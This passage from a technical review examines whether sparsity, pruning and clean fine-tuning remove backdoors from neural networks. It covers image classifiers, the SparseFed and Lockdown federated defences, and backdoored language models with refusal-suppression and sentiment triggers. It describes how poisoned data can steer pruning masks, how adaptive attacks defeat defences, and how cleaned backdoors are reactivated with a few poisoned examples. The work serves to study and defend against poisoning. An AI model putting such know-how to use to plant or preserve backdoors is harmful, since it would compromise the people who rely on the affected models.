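Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor even without pruning. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned dense ResNet-18 networks on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. For a BadNets attack, a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the attack success rate from 99.97% to 11.70% and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 90.48%. Doubling the learning rate reduced the attack success rate to 2.95%, but clean accuracy fell to 87.23%.

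Since the learning rate matters this much, a sparse network may look easier to clean only because the chosen rate suits it better. A fairer test would be to fine-tune both the dense and sparse networks at several learning rates, then compare their ASRs at equal clean accuracy.

An older defence, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. The second step is needed because, according to the paper, an attacker who expects pruning can hide the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate, and fine-tuning can change those neurons.

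In Wu and Wang's comparison, this older method left an average ASR of 21.3% across six attacks, while dense fine-tuning at the lower learning rate left 12.4%. The older method reduced clean accuracy less, by 2.00 points compared with 3.53. So pruning first doesn't always make a backdoor easier to remove, although this method prunes whole neurons and Jia's prunes individual weights.

In Jia's tests of forgetting a whole class, the benefit of sparsity also varied between networks. The table gives the percentage of the forgotten class's training images that each network misclassified after fine-tuning on the other classes. Higher is better, and full retraining scores 100%.

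| Network and data | Sparsity of pruned network | Dense, fine-tuned | Pruned, fine-tuned | Dense, with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 22.53 | 73.64 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 15.00 | 46.39 | 93.11 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 83% | 63.60 | 74.66 | 99.85 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 83.10 | 91.67 | 98.57 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 49.76 | 57.84 | 96.46 |
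| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 28.00 | 34.94 | not reported |

Pruning adds 51 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only 7 for VGG-16, where the standard deviation across dense runs was 8.16. Forgetting a class is a different task from forgetting a patch, but the gap between the two networks is a reason not to assume that the ResNet-18 backdoor result holds for other networks. The sparsity penalty did better than pruning in every row that includes both.

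Sparsity helps possibly because it forces the trigger to share weights with ordinary recognition. When fewer weights remain, more of them have to serve both tasks, so clean fine-tuning is more likely to disturb the backdoor. If so, light pruning should help less. Consistent with this, *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found that the trigger still had a large effect on a text-retrieval model after pruning 30% of the weights and fine-tuning on clean data for 5 to 30 epochs. However, text retrieval differs from image classification in many ways.

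### Knowing which examples are clean

In Jia's experiment, the defender knows exactly which 5,000 images the attacker changed. A real defender would first have to find them. If a detector found 95% of them, 250 would remain in the fine-tuning set, or about 0.55% of it. That many were enough to backdoor Li and colleagues' dense networks, so fine-tuning on such a set could preserve the backdoor instead of removing it.

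A defender who can identify all the poisoned images can more simply retrain from scratch without them, which takes 40 more minutes for a small ResNet-18. Jia's method becomes attractive when retraining would take a lot of compute, provided the defender still has the original training data.

Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, but may be able to collect a small trusted set, like Wu and Wang's 500 images. They then don't need to find the poisoned examples, though the trusted images must suit the model's task. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) notes that most leading defences assume access to such a set, and calls this a significant limitation in practice.

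### Whether the backdoor returns

A low ASR after fine-tuning may mean the backdoor is gone, or that it's inactive and easy to restore. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) tests this by training cleaned networks on a few poisoned examples, fewer than 1% of the number in the original attack. A network that never had the backdoor can't learn it from so few. Every cleaned network in the study quickly regained a high ASR, which suggests parts of the backdoor remained.

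In later tests, backdoors also returned after pruning defences. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied Fine-Pruning and another pruning defence, CLP, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. As few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a reactivation attack restored the backdoor in a vision transformer that had been treated with Wu and Wang's pruning method.

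*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) provides the clearest control, using a language model fine-tuned through an adapter, a small set of added weights. It reduced a backdoored adapter's ASR to 0% by removing one direction from the adapter's weights, which did not make the model sparse. One epoch of training on five poisoned examples then brought the ASR back to 100%. The same training left the ASR at 0% in both the original language model and a model with a cleanly trained adapter, so five examples weren't enough to teach the backdoor from scratch.

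An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) kept the cleaned network fixed and optimized the trigger against it. In half of the cases tested, the new trigger worked on at least half of the inputs. This may partly reflect how easily small perturbations fool the network, which is a weakness of clean networks too.

No published study appears to have run the retraining test on a weight-sparse classifier cleaned by Jia's method. The test would need a control network with the same mask, trained only on clean images. If a few poisoned images restored the backdoor in the cleaned network but did not create it in the control, the cleaned network's surviving weights would still hold part of the backdoor. If both networks learned the backdoor equally fast, and faster than clean networks with masks from clean data, the poisoned mask would be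 making the backdoor easier to learn.

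## Networks that are sparse from the start of training

A network that is sparse from the first training step has no dense predecessor to inherit weights from. If it has a backdoor after training on poisoned data, it must have learned the backdoor during that training, though the mask may have contributed. The few direct tests suggest that such networks can learn a backdoor much as dense ones do. None of these tests covers SET or RigL in ordinary training, so most of the evidence for those methods is indirect.

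### How SNIP, SET and RigL choose connections

SNIP scores every connection in an untrained network and removes those with the lowest scores. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?*, give the score of a weight w as

|w| · |∂L/∂w|,

where L is the loss on training data. Removing the weight changes it by −w, and the gradient ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss changes with the weight. The product therefore estimates how much the loss would change without that connection. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. SNIP would keep the smaller weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the larger one.

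SET and RigL instead revise the mask during training. Both regularly replace their smallest weights with the same number of new connections, as *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes. SET picks the new connections at random, and RigL picks the missing connections with the largest gradients. A missing connection has a weight of zero, but it still has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. RigL therefore has to compute gradients for the whole network each time it changes the mask.

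### Where poison could enter

What follows is reasoning from how the methods work, not an experimental finding.

At 1% poisoning, a batch of 128 images contains 1.28 patched images on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. If SNIP scores the connections on a single batch of this size, the patched images can hardly affect the mask. Their gradients also can't be much larger than those of clean images, because an untrained network does about equally badly on every image.

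Patched images may all push a weight in the same direction, while the gradients from clean images partly cancel. Suppose every image contributes a gradient of size a, with a random sign for clean images and the same sign for all patched ones. With n images and a poisoning rate of p, the patched images add up to pna and the clean ones to roughly √((1 − p)n) · a. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the patched total is about 11% of the clean total for one batch of 128, but more than twice the clean total for all 50,000 training images. The trigger should therefore have very little effect on a mask scored on one batch, but might noticeably affect one scored on the whole poisoned dataset. Real clean gradients rarely cancel this thoroughly, which would reduce the influence of the poison.

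SET adds connections at random, so poisoned images can affect which connections survive but not which ones it adds. Over enough updates, SET can still add connections that help to detect the patch. Suppose a layer has 1,000 possible connections, of which 100 are active, and five of the missing ones would help. If each update replaces 20 connections, it has about a 10% chance of adding at least one of the five. After 21 updates, the chance is about 90%. Training on the patched images can then enlarge the new weight enough for it to survive the next removal.

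Poisoned images can influence RigL's choice of connections more directly. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the network's output is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label. For a clean image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, this vector has a length of about 0.01. For a patched frog labelled "truck" that the network still classifies as "frog" with 99% confidence, the length is about 1.4. That one image's output gradient is larger than the sum of the other 127 in its batch, even if those all point the same way. As long as the network fails on patched images, RigL should tend to add the connections that would help it learn the backdoor.

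It would also have many chances to do so. A run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 has 78,200 training steps. If RigL updates the mask every 100 steps until the end of training, it makes 782 updates, and about 566 of them use a batch with at least one patched image.

A mask chosen at random before training and then kept fixed can't depend on the poisoned data. A network with such a mask learns any backdoor during training, so fixed random masks are a useful baseline for all the other methods.

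### Masks compared on poisoned data

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of mask on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a coloured patch. Masks from iterative pruning, one-shot magnitude pruning and SNIP all produced the extremely sparse winning Trojan tickets described earlier, but random masks did not. The caption of their plot also lists GraSP, which scores connections by their effect on the gradients, but the plot has no curve for it.

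The SNIP result is the most informative for networks that are sparse from the start. If Chen and colleagues applied SNIP before training, as is usual, the sparse network never contained weights from a trained dense network, and the patched images probably had little effect on its mask. The simplest explanation is that the few remaining weights learned the backdoor from the data, provided the high ASR reflects a real backdoor and not a network that predicts the attacker's class for almost any input.

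Chen and colleagues take the failure of random masks as evidence that an appropriate sparse pattern is important for capturing the backdoor. At this sparsity, however, a random mask can easily disconnect the network from its input. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights. If a mask removes 99.95% of the network's weights at random, the chance that it removes all 432 is

0.9995⁴³² ≈ 81%.

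Such a network receives no information about the image and gives every input the same output, so it can't have a backdoor. Random masks that keep a sensible proportion of each layer's connections, like the random tickets that matched lottery tickets in Su and colleagues' experiments, would be a fairer comparison. If they also failed, the choice of individual connections would be a more convincing explanation.

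The comparison is less informative about the sparsities that engineers use, because Chen and colleagues report the backdoor's survival below 90% sparsity only for iterative pruning.

### A fixed random mask at 75% sparsity

*Lockdown*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues, provides evidence from federated learning at a more practical sparsity. It presents a backdoor defence in which each client trains only part of a shared network and revises its mask by RigL's rule. One control experiment turned the revisions off, so every client used the same random mask throughout training.

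In the simulation, 40 clients, four of them malicious, trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Each malicious client poisoned half of its images, which is 5% of the whole training set when all clients hold equal amounts of data. The mask kept about 1.65 million of the network's 6.57 million weights.

| ASR, % | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network, no defence | 66.1 | 86.4 |
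| Huang's method at zero sparsity | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Fixed random mask, 75% sparsity | 49.4 | 85.3 |

With the fixed mask, clean accuracy was within half a point of the dense network's in both settings, so the result is a backdoor rather than a general loss of accuracy. A network with three quarters of its connections missing at random can therefore learn a backdoor.

The drop from 66.1% to 49.4% could be mostly variation between runs rather than partial protection. Huang and colleagues note that their method reduces to ordinary dense training at zero sparsity, so the first two rows should be nearly equal. With different data, they are 16.1 points apart, which is almost as large as the 16.7-point drop in the other column. The fixed mask also made almost no difference with different data.

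When clients could revise their masks, the attack success rate fell to 7.1% with similar data and 3.4% with different data. The defence also deletes every weight that fewer than 20 of the 40 clients have kept, so this result doesn't show that RigL itself resists poisoning. A single network trained on one poisoned dataset can't use that deletion step, because there are no other clients to compare it with.

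The same experiments do support the idea that poisoned data can steer a gradient-guided mask. On MNIST, Huang and colleagues applied one client's mask at a time to the first layer of the shared network. Large weights on the trigger's pixels remained under a malicious client's mask but not under an honest client's. However, half of the data the malicious client used to compute its gradients was poisoned, so a mask grown at 1% poisoning might show much less of the trigger.

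They also replaced RigL's growth rule with random growth, as in SET. With similar data, the defended network's ASR was 13.0% with random growth and 1.4% with gradient-guided growth. Their explanation is that gradients lead clients with different data to choose more distinct connections, which makes the malicious ones easier to remove. If so, poison affects RigL's masks more than SET's, and the defence works because of this. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the gradient-guided method has an ASR of 7.1% elsewhere in the paper.

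### Wrong labels and a shared trigger

Sparse networks can ignore some wrong labels, which is one reason to expect them to resist poisoning. Arora and colleagues randomly permuted 20% of the training labels, pruned networks of many sizes with IMP and selected the version of each network with the lowest test error. These are lottery tickets, so the evidence applies to small trained networks in general, not specifically to networks that start sparse.

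| Network and data | Weights, full → pruned | Sparsity | Test error, full → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 128,271 → 17,211 | 86.6% | 14.3% → 14.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,689,080 → 19,647 | 98.8% | 18.7% → 13.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 23,725,050 → 57,356 | 99.8% | 13.7% → 12.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 89,400 → 4,908 | 94.5% | 17.6% → 5.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8,841,000 → 17,094 | 99.8% | 9.1% → 9.7% |

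Pruning helped most when the full network had the highest test error. For the largest MNIST network, it slightly increased the error. The selection used test error, which makes the pruned networks look a little better than they would on new data.

A network has to store far more information to fit random labels than to detect a trigger. A random label from ten classes contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so fitting 10,000 of them requires about 33,000 bits. A 5×5 colour patch has 75 values, or 600 bits at eight bits per value, and the target class adds another 3.3. This is an overestimate, since the network doesn't need to store each pixel exactly. The total is the same whether the attacker patches 500 images or 5,000.

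Mislabelled images and patched images also affect training differently. If 500 mislabelled images push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about √500 ≈ 22 times that of one image. If 500 patched images push in a shared direction, their combined push in that direction is 500 times that of one image. A sparse network can therefore be too small to memorize the scattered errors but still have ample capacity to learn the trigger.

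A simple rule may need very few weights. In Arora and colleagues' tests with artificial data, the best pruned networks for separating two clusters in 100 dimensions had roughly 200 to 500 weights. Detecting a fixed patch is a different task, but it may be similarly simple.

### Hard examples

Xiao and colleagues trained sparse networks on difficult images with correct labels. They first trained a network on all the data and scored each image by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. They then trained networks from scratch on the highest-scoring half of the images, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet34 on TinyImageNet, at sparsities from 10% to 90%.

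Most sparse methods matched or beat dense training at some sparsity level. SNIP and SET did particularly well at high sparsity, and their advantage grew when the training set contained only the hardest 30% of images. Lottery tickets reset to their initial weights got worse, perhaps because training on hard images had produced poor masks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that sparse networks overfit less when data are scarce.

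A patched image is unlikely to be hard in this sense. Once a network has learned the trigger, it might give a patched frog labelled "truck" a 99% probability of being a truck, for a score of about 0.01. An unpatched frog with the wrong label "truck" would score about 1.4 if the network confidently classified it as a frog. Selecting the hardest images would therefore find scattered label errors but miss most of the backdoor examples. A network's success on hard images thus gives little reason to expect it to be either resistant or vulnerable to a trigger.

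Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with added noise or blur. On the full dataset, the sparse methods beat dense training mainly at lower sparsities, possibly because very sparse networks lacked the capacity to learn so many difficult images. But a network could become too small for ordinary image recognition long before it became too small to learn a backdoor's trigger patch.

They also observed that keeping more connections in the early layers helped accuracy, especially for methods that train from scratch. Those layers are where a network could most easily detect a small patch. A sparse network designed to recognise ordinary images well may therefore keep the connections an attacker needs.

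### Corrupted test images

Dynamic sparse training can make networks more robust to input changes that were absent from training. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on images with 19 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. SET at 50% sparsity was more accurate than dense training on 18 of the 19 types. The best results generally came at moderate sparsities, in some cases as low as 10%, and the advantage over dense training was largest for strong noise.

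Wu and colleagues attribute this to the changing mask, which they say acts as a regularizer. In their analysis, the sparse networks rely more on low-frequency features, such as broad shapes, and less on high-frequency ones, such as fine texture and pixel noise. A small patch with sharp edges contains a lot of high-frequency detail, so a network trained with SET or RigL might learn it more slowly than a dense network.

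However, this study trained its networks on clean images and used corrupted images only for testing, so training never rewarded the networks for responding to noise. Training on a poisoned dataset does reward a network for detecting the patch, and a mild preference for broad shapes may not outweigh 500 images with the same patch and the same label. An attacker could also use a trigger without sharp edges.

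Robustness might even help the attacker. If SET makes a backdoored network better at recognising ordinary objects through noise, it might also help the network recognise a noisy trigger. A printed sticker photographed in bad light could then trigger the backdoor more reliably. A test would add the corruptions to triggered images and measure ASR. Wu and colleagues studied clean networks, so they had no reason to run it.

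### Model size and poison counts

Research on language models has tested how the number of parameters affects poisoning, but not how sparsity does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents backdoored models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

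The smallest model has about 4.6% as many weights as the largest, the same share the largest would keep at 95.4% sparsity. But a small dense model has fewer units with all their connections, while a large sparse model has many units with few connections each. Souly and colleagues also increased the training data along with the model size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of weights. And 600 million weights should be far more than a model needs to learn one trigger, so the result doesn't show whether a model with very few weights would fail to learn it.

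### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained networks with SET, RigL and fixed random masks on the same poisoned dataset in non-federated training. This would be a fairly small experiment on CIFAR-10. The sparse networks should have the same sparsity and the same share of weights in each layer, with a dense network as a reference. To avoid a ceiling effect, the experiment should include poisoning rates below 1% and count the training steps each network needs to learn the backdoor.

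Two experiments would separate the influence of the mask from ordinary relearning. For SNIP, the experimenter could score the connections once on clean images and once on poisoned ones, then train both of the resulting networks on the poisoned set. For RigL, one run could compute the growth gradients on trusted clean images while training the weights on poisoned data. If that run learned the backdoor more slowly than standard RigL, the poison would be acting partly through the choice of new connections. Equal speeds would suggest that the network learns the trigger with whatever connections it has.

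## Sparse updates and subnetworks in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can't inspect the clients' data, so a few clients may train on poisoned examples. Researchers have proposed sparsity during training as a protection against this.

The SparseFed defence applies only a small number of weight changes in each round, while the Lockdown defence gives each client a sparse subnetwork to train. Both greatly reduced attack success in their developers' tests, but most of the protection seems to require limiting each client's influence in SparseFed and comparing clients in Lockdown, in addition to sparsity.

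### SparseFed: clip, combine, apply the largest changes

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, proposed the following procedure for each round:

1. The server sends the current model to a random group of clients.
2. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update u, which lists the change it wants to make to every weight.
3. If the length of the update, ‖u‖, exceeds a limit L, clipping multiplies the whole update by L/‖u‖.
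4. The server averages the clipped updates and adds the result to a memory of earlier changes that it has not yet applied.
5. The server applies the k largest entries in the memory to the model, clears them and keeps the rest for later rounds.

Clipping forces the attacker to choose between changing a few weights a lot and many weights a little. Suppose clipping limits each client's update to an L2 norm of L = 5, and two of the 100 clients in a round are malicious. If both put their whole update into one weight, they move the average update to that weight by 2 × 5/100 = 0.1. If they spread it evenly over 10,000 weights, each entry is 5/√10,000 = 0.05 and moves the average by only 0.001. Honest clients who agree on a change of 0.01 move the average by almost 0.01, so the server applies their change before the attacker's.

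The memory weakens this argument, because step 5 postpones small changes instead of discarding them. A malicious change of 0.001 that recurs in every round adds up to 0.01 after ten rounds, unless honest updates cancel it.

### The robustness bound

Panda and colleagues also give a formal argument. They bound the distance between the final poisoned model and the model that the same training would have produced without the attack, adding up the absolute differences over all weights. If the server applies every change, the bound is

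R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ · ρ.

If it applies only k changes per round, and 2k is less than d, the bound becomes

R = Λ(1 + 2kc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ).

- **Λ** is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds.
- **d** is the number of weights.
- **c** measures how strongly a change in the model can alter any one entry of the next update.
- **ρ** is the most the attacker can add to the combined update in one round.
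- **γ** limits the error that comes from leaving entries out.

The powers appear because errors compound. A malicious change in an early round alters the model, which alters the honest updates in every later round. With sparse updates, this error can spread through at most 2k weights per round, k from the poisoned run and k from the clean one. The ResNet-9 in their experiments has 6,568,640 weights, so k = 1,000 reduces the number of weights that can spread the error by a factor of about 3,300. The drawback of sparse updates is the extra 2γ.

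However, the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything about such a network. The learning rate rises to 0.2 and falls again over 2,400 rounds, so Λ is about 240. With c = 1/4, the value that Panda and colleagues derive for a single-layer network, the factor (1 + 2kc)^Λ is 501²⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁴⁸. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. The bound gives a reason why sparse updates might help, but only experiments can show that they do.

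### What the experiments attacked

The main CIFAR-10 experiment simulated 10,000 clients with five images each, all from one class. Each round included 100 clients, about two of which were malicious and sent identical updates. The malicious clients tried to make the model give chosen wrong labels to 500 particular images. They succeeded on 100% of these images when the server used clipping alone, 36.2% when it used Bulyan (a rule that discards outlying updates) and 4.6% when it used SparseFed.

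Sparsification without clipping failed too. In a separate test, attackers who could send updates of any size made the model mislabel every image they had chosen, because they could make their own entries the largest. The protection in these tests therefore came from combining sparsification with clipping.

It also had a cost in accuracy, which Panda and colleagues measured without any attackers:

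| Defence | Clean accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Clipping alone | 88.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 87.0 |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 83.2 |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 79.8 |

The paper reports a loss of no more than 1%, which fits k = 50,000 if clipping is the baseline. But its main text gives k = 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and its appendix gives 5,000 for most experiments. The attack success rate of 4.6% therefore probably came with a loss of about 7 to 10 points compared with no defence.

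The 500 images also had no trigger in common. A shared trigger would push the weights in the same direction, which is more likely to produce some of the largest entries. This experiment may therefore overstate the protection against a backdoor.

A second experiment did use a single rule: classify handwritten 7s as 1s. Attack success was 100% with clipping alone and 2.86% with SparseFed. However, honest clients have correctly labelled 7s, so their updates oppose this attack. Their updates may not oppose a backdoor triggered by a patch, because they have no images with the attacker's patch.

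The test closest to a real trigger used a language model trained on Reddit posts. The attacker wanted it to complete a phrase about people in Athens with the word "rude". The attack took hold slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, then faded faster after the attacker left. Panda and colleagues did not tune k for this model, and they left a detailed study of how long such backdoors last to later work.

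An adaptive attack in which the attacker knew exactly which entries the server would apply did little better than the basic attack. But in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) found that a stronger attack could backdoor a model trained with SparseFed when four of the 20 clients were malicious.

### A sparse update leaves a dense model

SparseFed makes the updates sparse but leaves the model dense. A weight that the server doesn't update in a given round keeps its current value, which is usually not zero, and different weights can change in different rounds. Over 2,400 rounds, the server makes 2.4 million changes with k = 1,000 and 12 million with k = 5,000, which is enough to change every weight in the ResNet-9 at least once.

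The final network therefore has as many usable weights as one trained without the defence, and the same capacity to store a backdoor triggered by a patch. SparseFed's results provide no evidence on whether a lottery ticket or a pruned network would resist poisoning. Lockdown is more relevant to that question because its clients train sparse networks and its final model is sparse.

### Why Lockdown doesn't wait until after training

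The obvious way to use sparsity against a federated backdoor is to prune the network after training. Huang and colleagues tried this with CLP, which removes the channels whose output can change most when the input changes slightly. A channel that detects a small patch should score high on this measure. They applied CLP to two backdoored ResNet-9 networks, one trained centrally and the other by federated averaging.

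In the federated network, the channels of the last convolutional layer had similar sensitivities, so CLP couldn't identify the ones to remove. Reducing the attack success rate to about 30% also reduced clean accuracy by roughly 35 points. The channels had similar norms too, which would be a problem for the magnitude-based defence of Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues use the term poison-coupling for this statistical similarity between the weights that serve the backdoor and those that serve ordinary recognition.

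Their evidence is a comparison of two networks under one attack and one pruning method, so it doesn't show that pruning always fails after federated training. Their proposed remedy is to stop malicious clients from training every weight in the first place. At 75% sparsity, Lockdown works as follows:

1. All clients start with the same random mask, which keeps a quarter of the weights.
2. In each round, a client trains only the weights in its own mask.
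3. Between rounds, the client revises its mask by RigL's rule, using gradients on its own data.
4. The server averages the clients' changes. A client contributes nothing to a weight outside its mask.
5. After the last round, the server counts how many clients' masks include each weight. With 40 clients, it sets a weight to zero if fewer than 20 masks include it.

In the last step, the clients vote on each weight. Four malicious clients can keep a weight only if at least 16 honest clients also vote to keep it. Unlike in the mask-similarity defence that Yin and colleagues proposed, the server doesn't have to identify the malicious clients. No training follows the vote, so the malicious clients can't teach the model the backdoor again.

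The count depends on the clients starting from the same mask. If they chose masks independently at random, the average weight would be in only 10 of the 40 masks, and almost no weights would be in 20 or more.

When clients had different kinds of data, Lockdown reduced the ASR by 83 points and clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Krum, which uses only the update closest to the others, reduced the ASR by 86.1 points but clean accuracy by 43.6. RLR, which reverses changes to weights when clients disagree about the direction, reduced the ASR by only 14.2 points and clean accuracy by 16.2. Krum and RLR also compare clients, so comparison alone isn't enough. Lockdown seems to do better because it compares which weights clients need, and honest clients with different data can still agree on many of those.

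### Sparsity or agreement?

Huang's fixed-mask control keeps each surviving weight in all 40 masks, so the vote deletes none of them. This separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of the vote.

When clients have similar data, sparsity alone accounts for at most 16.7 points of the full defence's 59-point reduction in attack success rate. When their data differ, it accounts for about one point of an 83-point reduction. The rest of the reduction appears only when clients can revise their masks.

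Sparsity still matters, because it gives the masks room to differ. Huang and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the defence in place:

| Sparsity | ASR, similar data, % | ASR, different data, % | Clean accuracy, similar data, % | Clean accuracy, different data, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4 | 70.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| 20% | 61.1 | 52.6 | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 14.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
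| 75% | 7.1 | 3.4 | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 88.3 | 85.0 |

At zero sparsity, every client keeps every weight, so there is nothing to vote on. At 20% sparsity, most weights are in every client's mask, so malicious clients can train the backdoor into weights that the vote won't affect. This table would look like good evidence that sparse networks resist backdoors without the fixed-mask control.

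Lockdown normally removes a larger share of the weights in bigger layers. Removing the same share from every layer had little effect on the backdoor, changing the ASR by at most two points, but it reduced clean accuracy by 8.4 points when clients had similar data and 10.6 points when their data differed.

Very little mask revision is needed to lower the ASR. At the lowest nonzero rate that Huang and colleagues tested, a client replaces one weight in 100,000 at each revision, or about 66 in the whole network. Over 200 revisions, that would be less than 1% of the weights in its mask. With similar data, the ASR still fell from 49.4% under the fixed mask to 5.2%, and with different data it fell from 85.3% to 8.5%. These drops are too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

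Perhaps the backdoor is concentrated in the few weights that malicious clients add because of the trigger, and the vote then deletes those weights. But these clients also train the other weights in their mask on poisoned images, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the fixed-mask control. The explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had counted the deleted weights and measured the ASR just before and after the deletion at this revision rate.

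Across different poisoning rates, models with the vote had an ASR as much as 80 points lower than models without it, and clean accuracy as much as 60 points higher. The gain in clean accuracy makes the drop in ASR harder to interpret. Before the vote, the shared model combines weights from all the clients' masks, and no client has trained that combination as a whole. The resulting damaged model might assign many images to the attacker's class even without the trigger, so the 80-point drop might overstate how much of the backdoor the vote removed.

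A control would delete the same number of randomly chosen weights in each layer instead of using the vote. If the ASR stayed high, agreement between clients would explain the vote's effect. If the ASR fell as far as it does with the vote, the backdoor would be fragile and counting masks would be unnecessary.

### What a vote cannot remove

A vote can only remove weights that most honest clients don't need. If a trigger relies on features that the model also uses for ordinary images, such as a detector for white edges, honest clients will vote to keep the weights involved. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who knows which weights will survive can defeat Lockdown. They consider this knowledge hard to obtain because each client receives only part of the model. They don't claim that the defence would withstand every attack designed for it.

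## Pruning poisoned models for deployment

Someone who downloads a language model and prunes it to save memory may have no reason to suspect a backdoor. They don't know the trigger and have no poisoned data. If they also don't retrain the model, any backdoor left after pruning must come from the surviving weights, so this kind of pruning tests weight inheritance more cleanly than IMP does. In the few relevant experiments, pruning weakened some backdoors and left others intact. Reports that pruning strengthens a backdoor lack a necessary control.

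Low sparsities matter little for deployment because they save little memory. A pruned model has to record which weights remain, for example with one extra bit per position. If each weight takes 16 bits, 10% sparsity reduces the average from 16 bits per position to 0.9 × 16 + 1 = 15.4, a saving of less than 4%. At 50% sparsity the average is 9 bits, a saving of 44%. A user who wants a noticeably smaller model therefore has to remove something like half of the weights.

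### Two backdoors in language models

*ToxScreen* contains about 800 backdoored versions of six instruction-tuned language models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. Its developers fine-tuned most of them at a poisoning rate of 10% and the rest at 1 or 5%. Some triggers are fixed, such as the word "pls" at the start or end of a prompt, while others are broader, such as any reference to Joe Biden. The training data also include the same instructions with normal answers and no trigger, which teaches the model to depend on the trigger.

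The developers pruned every backdoored model in the five ways described earlier. The published figures cover two backdoors. When the trigger is present, refusal suppression makes the model answer harmful requests, and sentiment steering makes its answers strongly negative.

| Backdoor | Pruning | ASR, % | MMLU | ASR kept | MMLU above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | None | 21 | about 0.58 | | |
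| Refusal suppression | Attention heads, 50% | 10 | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers, 50% | 7 | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression | Individual weights across the model, 50% | 2 | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Sentiment steering | None | 46 | 0.58 | | |
| Sentiment steering | Heads or MLP layers, 50% | 26 | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |
| Sentiment steering | 90% | 61–81 | 0.24 | 133–176% | none |

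The ASR of 2% at an MMLU of 0.30 therefore applies only to refusal suppression at 50% sparsity, not to the sentiment backdoor or to 90% sparsity.

The last two columns compare each pruned average with the unpruned one. *ToxScreen* treats an MMLU of 0.43 to 0.45 as about 75% of the unpruned score, but guessing would score 0.25, and the models kept only 55 to 61% of their score above chance. The refusal-suppression backdoor kept 48% of its ASR after attention heads were removed, which isn't much lower. It kept 33% after MLP layers were removed, which better supports the study's conclusion that refusal suppression degrades faster than general ability. The sentiment backdoor weakened at almost exactly the same rate as MMLU.

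Few users would deploy a model that had lost 40% of its measured knowledge. The study also tested 10% sparsity, where the models were probably still useful, but gives no figures for that level.

ASR also has a floor, because a model may answer some harmful requests without any trigger. For the strongest refusal-suppression backdoor in each of the six unpruned models, the average ASR was 54% with the trigger and 15.5% without it. The pruning experiment starts from an ASR of only 21%, presumably because it includes many weaker backdoors. If the models in that experiment also answered about 15% of harmful requests without the trigger, the trigger would account for only 6 of the 21 points. Most of the drop from 21% to 2% would then be unrelated to the backdoor.

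Refusal suppression also needs a competent model, because the classifier that scores it checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. A model with an MMLU of 0.30 might still stop refusing when the trigger is present but produce an answer too garbled to count. Counting refusals separately would show whether pruning had removed the trigger's effect or only the model's ability to give a usable answer.

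### A stronger backdoor or a damaged model

At 90% sparsity, the sentiment backdoor's ASR rose from 46% to between 61 and 81% while MMLU fell to chance. The study interprets this as amplification in some cases, but, as noted earlier, a damaged model might give such answers with or without the trigger. A backdoor has become stronger only if the trigger makes more difference than before, which depends on

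gap = ASR with the trigger − ASR without the trigger.

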